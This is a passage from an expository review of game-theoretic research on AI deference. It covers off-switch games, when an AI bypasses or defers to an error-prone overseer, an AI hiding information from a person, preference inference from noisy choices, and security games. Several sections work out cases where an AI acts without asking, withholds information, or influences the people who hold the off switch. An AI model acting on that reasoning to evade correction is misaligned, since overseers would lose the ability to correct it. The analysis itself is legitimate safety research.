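A logit person is equally likely to err on an action worth +10 and on one worth −10. Real overseers may lean one way. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed any pattern of mistakes and any belief about U. They showed that the AI's best choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how often the person is right in each case. Waiting beats acting when the harm she can be expected to prevent exceeds the good she can be expected to block. (The paper misprints this comparison, but it follows from the expected payoffs in the proof.)

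The same action, worth +10 or −10, could go to either of two overseers. The first approves every good action but catches only a tenth of the bad ones. The second catches every bad action but also blocks half of the good ones. Acting without waiting for approval yields 4 on average, while waiting yields 4.3 with the first overseer and 3.5 with the second. The AI therefore defers to the overseer who approves almost everything and bypasses the one who would stop every harmful action.

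Wängberg and colleagues treat a mistaken person as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this artificial, although the earlier result depends only on the probabilities of error. They also object that the AI in that model never learns what the person wants. In their own version, she first sends the AI a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. Her choices contain normally distributed noise. The AI estimates her payoffs from the comparisons and then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or ask her.

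As before, the AI defers to a person who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about her payoffs and her mistakes are rare enough. Asking may also take up her time. In the first example, deferring to a rational person gained 3 points, so a question that took more than 3 points' worth of her time would not be worth asking.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who can't rank options that are too close in value. Suppose the new recipe is worth 6, the old one is worth 5, and she can't tell apart recipes that differ by less than 2. When the AI asks, she picks both. Asking therefore yields two values, 6 and 5, each minus a small penalty for indecision. An AI that knows the values should make the new recipe without asking. An uncertain AI has to compare a pair of expected values with a single one, and the theory doesn't specify how. It will defer less readily if it judges the pair by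 the lower value than if it uses the higher one.

In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, an AI that kept only its single best estimate of the payoffs never deferred, while AIs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues therefore warn against neural networks that give no measure of uncertainty. But the simulation mostly illustrates their theorem, because an AI that treats its estimate as certain has nothing to learn from a noisy person.

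### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that the best joint plan can bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an AI has code for deleting files on her computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

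| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is because legacy code is worth running on average, and the person would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works.

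Beliefs now matter, because being asked tells her which code it is. Garber and colleagues also model a person who ignores this and chooses using only what she sees herself. They compare her to a level-1 player, since she doesn't consider why the AI asked. With such a person, they prove, giving her more information can make the outcome worse. Different payoffs show how:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
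| **Version 1.0** | +1 | +3 |
| **Version 1.1** | −5 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | −5 | −5 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the four payoffs for version 1 average +0.5, so she agrees to run the code. The AI can then switch itself off when it has code A and ask her when it has code B, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, version 1.1 looks bad on average, so she refuses even code B, and the AI can achieve an average of at most 0.67. A person who understood that the AI asks only about code B would do no worse with the extra digit.

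Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a similar failure in a warehouse. A robot plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf, which is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance of damage, so she expects the plan to be worth +49 on average and would approve it. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged. But asking reduces the payoff by 100 and she would say yes anyway, so the robot goes ahead without asking. Making her more precise wouldn't help, because her arithmetic is already correct. She would have to treat the question as a warning. Tong shows that she can learn to do this over repeated rounds, and can also learn about the danger from the outcomes she sees.

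The AI can also go wrong by assuming that the person ignores the AI when she chooses. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that she chooses as if working alone. For the second shape, she could start with either block, so she is half as likely to place one at the side as she would be for the first shape. If she places one there, the robot's probability for the first shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b).

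If b was below one third, this is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top. If she puts hers on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side. She gets the second shape either way, however precise the robot thinks she is. A robot that expects her to anticipate its interpretation would treat a block at the side as a deliberate signal and build the first shape. But it would misread someone who wanted the second shape and started at the side without thinking about the robot.

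### Showing the person less

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an AI that shares a person's payoff would ever keep information from her. They call an action observation interference if it leaves her with less information than another, otherwise equivalent action. An AI may interfere to convey what it knows, for instance by hiding software versions that won't work on her machine. It may also interfere to learn what she wants, by changing the choice she appears to face. Neither reason requires interference if the two can communicate freely and she plays her part optimally.

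A person's mistakes can give the AI another reason to withhold information. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The AI can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which tells her only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

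Emmons and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational person. Their β is the precision parameter λ used here, not noise. With the summary, the person's expected payoff is 4/(1 + exp(−4λ)). With the manual, it is the average of 1/(1 + exp(−λ)) and 7/(1 + exp(−7λ)).

| λ | Summary | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.26 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

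At λ = 1, a person with the manual picks the wrong setting 27 percent of the time when only 1 point is at stake. The summary makes every choice look like a 4-point one, which cuts her error rate on these choices to 2 percent. It also makes her slightly less careful when 7 points are at stake, but she loses less from this than she gains on the 1-point choices. At λ = 0.5, the 7-point mistakes are common enough that the manual is better. The summary is better only when λ is above about 0.77, and its advantage is never more than about 0.09 points. Showing the summary to a less precise person can lower her score by about 0.34 points, so an AI that is unsure of λ has good reason to show the manual.

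The calculation doesn't depend on the length of the documents, because a logit person reads both perfectly and errs only when the options seem close in value. The intuitive argument for the summary is that people misread long documents. If people do misread manuals, the case for the summary is stronger than calculated here, and its strength would depend on the document as well as on λ.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. She and the AI knew different things about the products, and the AI could hide some of the products from her. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her, even though the AI knew less about the products than she did. When she chose more precisely, hiding four wasted too much of what she knew.

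### When one noise level is not enough

All the logit calculations describe a person's noise with a single number. But in experiments, people chose less precisely when payoffs were hard to compare, and higher stakes didn't seem to make them as consistent as the logit rule implies. Both findings matter for oversight because the most serious harms may also be the hardest to spot.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, so acting has an expected value of 4.5. With β at 11.8, a logit person allows the action 70 percent of the time when it is good and stops it 99.98 percent of the time when it is bad, because the stakes are then much higher. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 6.65. But if the danger is a subtle flaw in a long piece of code, she may catch it only half the time. Waiting is then worth 4.15, less than acting.

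An AI that overestimates her in this way continues to defer, but its developers would be relying on a safeguard that misses half of the disasters it is supposed to stop. In a model like this, describing the person more accurately can make the AI less safe. If the developers corrected the estimate, the AI would calculate that it should act without asking, and the chance of a disaster would double from 2.5 to 5 percent.

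The AI can also defer too little. If researchers estimate β at 15 from hard decisions, the AI will expect her to be right 66 percent of the time about an action worth +10 or −10. If it is 70 percent confident that the action is good, it will bypass her. But if the decision is easy and she would get it right 95 percent of the time, bypassing her yields 4 on average, while deferring would yield 6.5.

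The laboratory evidence can't show how large these errors would be in practice, because nobody in those experiments was deciding whether to stop an AI.

### Reasons to defer besides expected payoff

In all these models, the AI defers only when it calculates that deferring has the higher expected value. That calculation depends on both its model of the person and its confidence in its own judgment. Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the AI is 95 percent sure it is good but is right about such actions only 70 percent of the time. Its overconfidence will lead it to bypass someone who is right 80 percent of the time, although waiting for her decision would yield 5 on average and acting yields only 4.

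One reply is to base deference on something other than the AI's uncertainty about what the person wants. Wängberg and colleagues list several approaches, including making the AI's payoff the same whether or not people intervene, and preventing it from learning that they could. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI defers because of the rewards it has learned. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, cites Elliott Thornley's proposal to give the AI incomplete preferences. No single scale then ranks all its options, so an argument that it should avoid shutdown to maximise its expected payoff doesn't apply.

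Clark also argues that protecting the off switch may not be enough. An AI that considers its goal settled and sees no value in correction benefits from anything that makes people less likely to intervene. It could leave the switch intact and influence the people who control the switch, even if its goal includes their welfare.

Unconditional deference also has drawbacks. In the first example, deferring to someone who is right 60 percent of the time yields 3 instead of 4, and the loss could be much greater for the car with the toddler. A rule that ignores the person's reliability in each decision still has to specify who is reliable enough to hold the switch.

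## How should an AI read a person's choices to learn what they want?

An AI can infer what a person wants by running a model of her backwards, from her choices to the payoffs that would explain them. Suppose she picks option A over option B 80 percent of the time. A perfect maximiser would do that only if the two were worth exactly the same. Under the logit rule, her choices imply that she prefers A, and they also carry information about how much:

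λ × (value of A − value of B) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

A is worth 1.39 more than B if λ is 1, and 2.77 more if λ is 0.5. These choices fit both answers equally well.

### How strong is a preference?

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows that the same ambiguity affects quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in zero-sum games. A careful player with little at stake chooses exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. The paper resolves this by assuming an overall size for the payoffs. If that assumption is wrong by a factor of five, every estimated payoff is wrong by the same factor, but the payoffs' relative sizes are still right.

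An AI that gets the scale of her preferences wrong still ranks her options correctly. It also predicts her choices correctly if it uses the same λ for inference and prediction, since only the product of λ and utility matters. The error matters when the AI weighs her preference against something it measured separately, such as the value of the time a question would take. It also matters when the AI balances two people's wishes. If it assumes the same λ for both, the one who chooses more carelessly will seem to care less about everything.

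Measuring utility in dollars can fix its scale. If a person picks A over B 80 percent of the time, but picks each half the time when B comes with a dollar, then A is worth a dollar more to her than B, and her λ is 1.39 per dollar.

This works only if λ stays the same across decisions, and the experiments on one-shot games suggest that it doesn't. Suppose she picks A over B 80 percent of the time in an easy comparison, and C over D 60 percent of the time in a hard one. With a single λ, the first preference looks 3.4 times as strong as the second. If her λ in the hard comparison is about a third of her λ in the easy one, the two preferences are nearly equal in strength.

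Developers make the single-λ assumption when they train chatbots on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the standard approach applies the logit rule to pairs of answers with one fixed λ (there called β), and proposes varying λ so that comparisons where the rater was probably biased count for less. This helps only when other comparisons give evidence about the same preference. If raters favour longer answers 80 percent of the time and nothing else in the data concerns length, a lower λ makes the AI infer a stronger liking for length, because the inferred difference in value between the longer and shorter answers is 1.39/λ.

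The person may also still be learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models her as following the logit rule using her current estimates of each option's value, and these estimates become more accurate over time. Her early choices are therefore a worse guide to her preferences than her later ones, even if λ stays constant.

### What did she expect the AI to do?

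When the result also depends on the AI's action, the AI needs to know what she expected of it. Take the matching pennies game again, with a person in the row role and an AI in the column role that doesn't know her prize x. If she believes that the AI will play Left with probability q, Top is worth qx − 40 cents more to her than Bottom. Solving the logit rule for x gives

x = [40 + ln(p/(1 − p))/λ] / q,

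where p is how often she picks Top. Goeree and Holt's row players picked it 96 percent of the time when the prize was 320 cents. With λ = 0.05, the inferred prize depends heavily on the belief:

| Assumed belief about the AI | Chance of Left | Inferred prize |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (it picks at random) | 50% | 207 cents |
| Level 3 in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 | 34% | about 300 cents |
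| Correct belief, as in QRE | 16% | 647 cents |

The level-3 figure is close to the truth partly by luck, since it would be about 210 if λ were 0.1. But for any λ, an AI that wrongly assumes her beliefs are correct will infer a prize about three times as large as an AI that assumes she is level 1 would.

Noti used this formula on the Bonn data from repeated games, with the opponents' actual choices as the belief. QRE's estimates came within 3 points of the hidden payoff 83 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for Nash equilibrium. Action-sampling did best on this measure, at 85 percent. Quantal regret managed only 81 percent, but it had the lowest root-mean-square error because its misses were rarely large. If a single bad estimate could do serious harm, that may be the better property to have. (The behavioural equilibrium methods had some help here. Noti used the λ and sample sizes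 that best fitted these same 12 games with every payoff known.)

People in the Bonn experiment had 200 rounds in which to learn what to expect. Chui (2023), in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, tried the harder case of games that people play once. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played 24 games with three actions per player. Chui then split each payoff into units of an imaginary good, worth v each, plus a payment in money, and tested how well different models could recover v from the choices. These are the average errors, as a share of the true value:

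| Model | v = 5 | v = 20 | v = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| QRE | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| QRE, some people choose at random | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, rule-following level 0 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| QRE, some people follow rules | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| Everyone follows rules | 13% | 12% | 12% |

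The rules are much like Wright and Leyton-Brown's level-0 rules, such as choosing the action with the highest possible payoff, but people follow them noisily. Once a model includes people who follow these rules, it matters little whether the remaining players are in equilibrium or reason in levels. Chui's explanation is that a rule-follower's choices still depend on the payoffs, while random choices reveal nothing about v, so a model that treats a third of people as choosing at random discards a third of the evidence.

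The payments let Chui separate v from λ. Without them, the estimates were off by up to a factor of ten. The players saw only the total payoffs, and Chui reused the same choices for every value of v, so the experiment leaves out any mistakes people would make in judging what the goods were worth to them.

### Why noise can help

A person who never made mistakes would in some ways be harder to read. Suppose option A is worth 10 cents more to her than option B, and an AI that knows λ watches 100 choices. If λ is 0.2, she picks A about 88 times, and the AI can estimate the gap with a standard error of about 1.5 cents. If λ is 1, she picks B about once in 22,000 choices, so the AI learns that A is better but almost nothing about how much better. Too much noise also makes the gap hard to estimate. If λ is 0.01, she chooses almost at random, and the standard error is 20 cents.

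Wu, Shen and colleagues (2022) generalized this in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*. A leader with m actions repeatedly commits to a strategy and watches a follower respond by the logit rule. If the leader could see the follower's exact choice probabilities, m well-chosen strategies would reveal the follower's payoffs, however many actions the follower has. The leader can't detect a constant added to all the follower's payoffs for one leader action, but this never affects what the follower does. In practice, the leader sees only one choice at a time, so the number of observations it needs grows roughly in proportion to m, and is larger when the follower rarely takes some action. With a perfectly rational follower, the number of observations grows exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case.

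Wu and colleagues assume that the leader knows λ, and they tested their method only on simulated followers. Their result is about how fast the AI learns if people follow the logit rule. A systematic bias would not help the AI learn in the same way, because the AI would mistake it for a preference.

The AI, as leader, also has to vary how often it plays each move. Suppose Top pays the person x if the AI plays Left and y if it plays Right, and the AI knows neither amount. If the AI plays Left with probability one half in every round, the person's choices depend only on x + y, so someone with prizes of 320 and 40 will act exactly like someone with prizes of 40 and 320. If the AI switched to always playing Left, the first person would strongly favour Top and the second would be indifferent.

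Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games no amount of data from one fixed policy lets the leader find a good policy. Their algorithm instead chooses policies that provide the information still missing. The leader's loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of interactions, so quadrupling the interactions roughly halves it, and no method can do much better. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a related condition for two noisy players in a zero-sum equilibrium. Each player with n actions gives n − 1 equations, so one two-by-two game can determine at most two unknowns.

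All of this assumes that the person responds to each policy on its merits. If she knows the AI is probing her, she may choose differently in order to teach it, or to mislead it if their interests conflict.

### Choosing in order to teach

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person literal if she acts for the result itself and pedagogic if she acts to show the AI what she wants. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

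Suppose the robot starts with a 50 percent chance that grass is allowed, then sees her on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, lowers that chance to one in three, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, lowers it to zero. These assumptions form a hierarchy much like level-k. The literal robot responds to a literal person, the pedagogic person responds to the literal robot, and the pedagogic robot responds to the pedagogic person.

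Now let a shortcut across the grass be worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't. The literal robot takes the shortcut whatever it sees, because even a one-in-three chance makes it worthwhile. The average payoffs are:

| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic robot** | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **Literal robot** | 1 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairings of person and robot rank in the same order, apart from ties, in every game where the two share a payoff. A pedagogic person with a pedagogic robot does best, followed by a pedagogic person with a literal robot, a literal person with a literal robot, and a literal person with a pedagogic robot. First, if the person is pedagogic, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one because it is the best response to her. Second, if the robot is literal, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a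 literal one because teaching is meant to improve on acting literally. Third, if the person is literal, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one because it is the best response to her. Only the second step assumes anything about the person, and it allows her to teach badly as long as she does no worse than she would by acting literally.

So mistaking a teacher for a literal person is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher, and the literal robot has the better worst case. But in the grass example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of people are teaching.

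Milli and Dragan tested this on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person crossed a grid of tiles in three colours to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points, so the robot had to tell apart eight possible sets of rules. In the literal half of the experiment, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other half, people knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. Many of them detoured across several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

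As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with literal people. But it did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could have been due to chance. With simulated people who taught exactly as the model assumes, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

Part of the reason is that not everyone in the teaching condition taught. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of the people in that condition better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified. A mixed model predicted people's moves much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's guesses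 about the rules.

Milli and Dragan conclude that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. They prove it with a small example that has two goals and three behaviours, one of them ambiguous. The better predictor has the correct frequency of the ambiguous behaviour under each goal. The worse predictor overstates that frequency under the second goal, so it always infers the second goal from the ambiguous behaviour. This inference is usually right because the second goal is twice as common in the data, but both models treat the goals as equally likely. With the correct starting odds, the better predictor would do just as well. Because one error can cancel another, an AI that corrects only one of them may end up worse off. In Chui's experiment, however, the model that predicted choices best also recovered v best.

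### Can choices alone reveal what someone wants?

Someone who loses at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalize this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour. Watching her in more situations therefore doesn't help the observer work out which reward function is hers.

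The usual response to this kind of problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails too. Three very simple explanations fit any behaviour:

- she wants nothing, and just happens to act this way;
- she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly;
- she wants the opposite of what she does, and gets everything wrong.

A realistic account of a person's choices would need far more detail, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway her when she buys wine. If a realistic account fits her choices, so does one that reverses both her wants and the planner that turns them into choices, and the two are about equally simple.

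The logit rule also can't distinguish a person who prefers A and usually picks the option they like more from one who prefers B and usually picks the option they like less. If someone chooses A 80 percent of the time, λ times the value gap between A and B must be about 1.39. Both numbers could be positive, or λ could be −1 and the gap −1.39. Researchers rule out the negative case by assuming that λ is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as a mistake and no observation could establish it. They see some hope of solving the problem, because people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. People must therefore share such assumptions, and an AI could use them too.

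Few would object to assuming that λ is positive, but a reasonable model can still be slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much damage such errors do when decisions unfold over many steps. A wrong λ is harmless if it is the only error, because the AI still ranks every plan correctly. But if the AI is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, then for some goals its conclusions have almost nothing to do with what she wants.

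Suppose a person can take 1,000 points now and give back 1,010 at the next step. If she values a point at the next step at 0.99 of a point now, she is almost indifferent and takes the offer about half the time. An AI that instead assumes 0.98 calculates that the offer gains her about 10 points. To explain why she often refuses, it has to infer a nonexistent dislike of the offer worth about 10 points, which could outweigh all her other concerns if those are worth only a point or two.

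This worst case requires large payoffs that nearly cancel, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such goals in advance might avoid some of the trouble, provided the person's true goals aren't among them. They also show that very different goals can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, someone who picks A 50.1 percent of the time and someone who picks it 49.9 percent of the time want opposite things. Their measure of error doesn't depend on how strong a preference is, so confusing these two people counts as a severe error, though neither would mind much which option she got. The confusion becomes serious if the AI then pursues the inferred goal where far more is at stake.

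One reply to the sceptics is to study people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that uses tasks with a known reward to estimate a person's λ, or her beliefs about what her actions lead to, and its own method also learns from such tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point from economics. Choices can't reveal both preferences and beliefs without further restrictions, but they can reveal what a serving player believes about her chances if we can assume she just wants to win the game.

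Estimating how a person errs from tasks where her goal is known replaces the assumption about mistakes with two others. The first is that she errs in the same way when her goal is unknown, but the evidence that λ and levels transfer between kinds of games is weak. The second is that the researchers are right about her goal in the original task. In the trust game, researchers who assumed that people wanted only money would have estimated a λ of zero for those who were being generous, and an AI that used that estimate in a new task would learn nothing from their choices.

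## What happens when an AI plans around a person's mistakes?

An AI that models how a person chooses can plan around her mistakes as well as interpret them. In a Stackelberg model, this means replacing the best-responding follower with one who chooses noisily or thinks only a step or two ahead, then recomputing the leader's best commitment.

### Guarding two targets

Suppose an AI has one guard for two targets, A and B. An attacker gains 10 from attacking A or 5 from attacking B if the target is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. The AI loses whatever the attacker gains. It commits to guarding A with probability c and B the rest of the time, and the attacker sees c before choosing a target.

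The attacker then gains 10(1 − c) on average from attacking A and 5c from attacking B. These are equal when c is 2/3, so the AI loses 3.33 on average whichever target the attacker chooses. Setting c to 2/3 is the AI's best commitment against an attacker who best-responds.

Now suppose the attacker follows the logit rule with λ = 0.2. If the AI guards A more often, she should switch to B, but she still attacks A fairly often by mistake. The AI does best by guarding A 78 percent of the time. She then attacks A 42 percent of the time, even though her average payoff is 2.2 from A and 3.9 from B. The AI loses 3.19 on average.

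The table gives the AI's average loss against four kinds of attacker. The level-1 attacker ignores the announced c, assumes the AI places its guard at random, and always attacks A.

| Chance of guarding A | Random attacker | λ = 0.2 | Best responder | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 78% | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.90 | 2.20 |
| 100% | 2.50 | 3.66 | 5.00 | 0 |

By raising cover from 67 to 78 percent, the AI gains 0.14 if it is right about the attacker and loses 0.57 if she is a best responder. The change helps on average only if the chance of meeting a best responder is below about 20 percent. It also leaves the AI worse off if the attacker is noisy but her true λ is above 0.41, about twice what the AI assumed. Assuming a higher λ doesn't improve this trade-off, because the best cover moves closer to 2/3 and the possible gain and loss shrink in the same proportion.

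Planning around a level-1 attacker is riskier. Always guarding A loses nothing against that attacker, but loses 5 against anyone who looks at where the guard goes.

### Experiments with gates and guards

In the two-target game, the AI could start from a plan that was safe against any attacker, because the AI's loss was always the attacker's gain. Most security problems aren't like this. An attacker may see little value in attacking a target that the defender badly wants to protect, and a plan that assumes a perfectly rational attacker will then leave that target almost unguarded.

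Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested what people do in such cases. They built an online game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Three guards protect eight gates, and the player picks one gate to attack. She sees the probability that each gate has a guard, the reward for attacking it unguarded and the penalty for getting caught. Because she sees these probabilities, she doesn't need to guess how the defender reasons, so Yang and colleagues used quantal response rather than level-k.

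The experiment compared ten defender strategies on seven sets of payoffs. At least 80 people recruited online played each of the 70 resulting games, with each point worth one cent and no feedback until the end. Three strategies assumed a quantal attacker, and two of these used the plain logit rule, with λ estimated from earlier players at 0.55 and 0.76. Under the rule with λ at 0.55, a gate worth one point more on average is 1.7 times as likely to attract an attack.

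All three quantal strategies did significantly better than the strategy for a perfectly rational attacker on six of the seven sets of payoffs. They beat a maximin strategy, which guards against the worst choice the attacker could make, on all seven, and they beat COBRA, the previous best method, on five. COBRA assumes that the attacker might pick any gate nearly as good as the best one. Yang and colleagues counted differences at the 10 percent level as significant. The strategies for the two values of λ did about equally well, so an error of that size in λ did little harm.

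One gate shows why the quantal strategies did better. It offered the attacker a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10, so COBRA guarded it at most 5 percent of the time. About 10 percent of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they did so while it was unguarded. The quantal strategies allow for some attacks on every gate, and their worst results were better than those of COBRA or the strategy for a rational attacker. Maximin usually had the best worst case but a lower average. A plan that allows for people's mistakes can therefore be safer than one that relies on people not making any.

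The logit rule predicts that the gate with the highest expected payoff will be the most popular, but 67 percent of players chose a different one. The rule's advantage was in predicting how players would spread over the other gates, but it missed that people are drawn to the least-guarded gate. Yang and colleagues added a term for this and tested it on four new sets of payoffs. In two of them, the defender stood to lose a lot from an attack on the least-guarded gate. More than 10 percent of players attacked that gate when the defender used the plain quantal strategies, and none did when the defender used the strategy with the added term.

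### What do attackers look at?

A method called MATCH, which does not model how the attacker chooses, soon outperformed the plain quantal strategy. When the attacker departs from her best choice, MATCH limits the defender's loss in proportion to how much the attacker's own payoff falls. In a comparison on more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better, even after researchers had re-estimated the quantal strategy's λ from plenty of data.

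Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noisy choice but changed what the attacker is trying to maximise. In their model, subjective utility quantal response, she follows the logit rule (with λ set to 1) on a simple score:

score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty, where the penalty is a negative number.

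The weights are estimates from 33 people who played ten games. With these weights, an extra 10 percentage points of protection deters people as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. If people judged gates by expected payoff, the equivalent cut would depend on the gate. It would be 1.6 points for a gate with a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and a guard three-eighths of the time.

The new model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51 percent of 100 test games, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response. Nguyen and colleagues then used it to plan the defence, and compared the results with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs:

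| Attackers | New model significantly better | No clear difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They chose somewhat more precisely than the online workers: in the ordinary quantal model, their λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. They were still far from perfectly rational, since the new model did better than the strategy for a rational attacker on all 22 sets of payoffs. Its smaller lead over MATCH was expected, because its weights were estimated from other people's choices. With 24 gates, re-estimating the weights from 388 choices restored most of the lead.

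Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the same attacker score and tuned it with the new model. The new model then did better in only five comparisons and MATCH in three, while 14 had no clear winner. Much of the new model's original advantage therefore seems to have come from information about what attackers pay attention to, which also helps a cautious planner.

In a later experiment on opportunistic crime, Zhang and Tambe predicted choices even more accurately by combining this model with prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Prospect theory alone had done poorly in the earlier gates experiment. It predicted that every player would choose the same gate, but more than 70 percent chose a different one.

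People outside the laboratory also have to work out the defender's strategy. Pita, Yang and colleagues add a bias to the quantal model for attackers who see the strategy imperfectly, in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*. In the two-target game, suppose an attacker best-responds to an estimate of c that is a quarter of the way from the true figure to 50 percent. If the AI guards A 72 percent of the time, she thinks the figure is 66.5 percent and attacks A. The AI then loses 2.8, compared with 3.6 if she saw the true figure and attacked B.

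The US Coast Guard has used a quantal model of attackers to schedule patrols in the port of Boston. Attacks on ports are rare, so it is hard to tell from experience whether the model is right. Yang (2017) applies the approach to protecting wildlife, where poachers strike often enough for rangers to re-estimate the model. But poachers don't see a table of probabilities and payoffs, so the results with online players may not carry over to them.

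### Finding the best plan

Planning for a best responder is fairly easy in small games. For each action the follower might take, the leader finds its best strategy among those that make this action the follower's best response. Each of these is a linear problem, which computers solve quickly. The leader then picks the best of the resulting strategies.

A quantal follower takes every action with some probability, and these probabilities change nonlinearly as the leader adjusts its strategy. The leader's average payoff can therefore have several peaks. Yang and colleagues started from many random strategies, improved each one step by step and kept the best result, but this method can miss the highest peak.

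Černý, in *Commitment and Coordination in Boundedly Rational Interactions*, develops methods that limit how far the answer can be from the best one. Some of them use an approach named after Werner Dinkelbach. Under the logit rule, the AI's average loss in the two-target game is a fraction N/D, where

N = A·exp(λA) + B·exp(λB) and D = exp(λA) + exp(λB),

and A and B are the attacker's average payoffs from the two targets. Fractions are awkward to minimise, so the method guesses a loss v and looks for the cover that makes N − vD as small as possible. If the result is negative, that cover loses less than v, and its loss becomes the next guess. Starting from 3.33, the guesses fall to 3.19 and stop. The subtraction is easier to handle than the fraction, though still not simple in large games. Černý reports that these methods are several orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose software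 for problems of this kind. The thesis also covers games with a sequence of moves, in which the leader has to plan for many more situations.

### Merging into traffic

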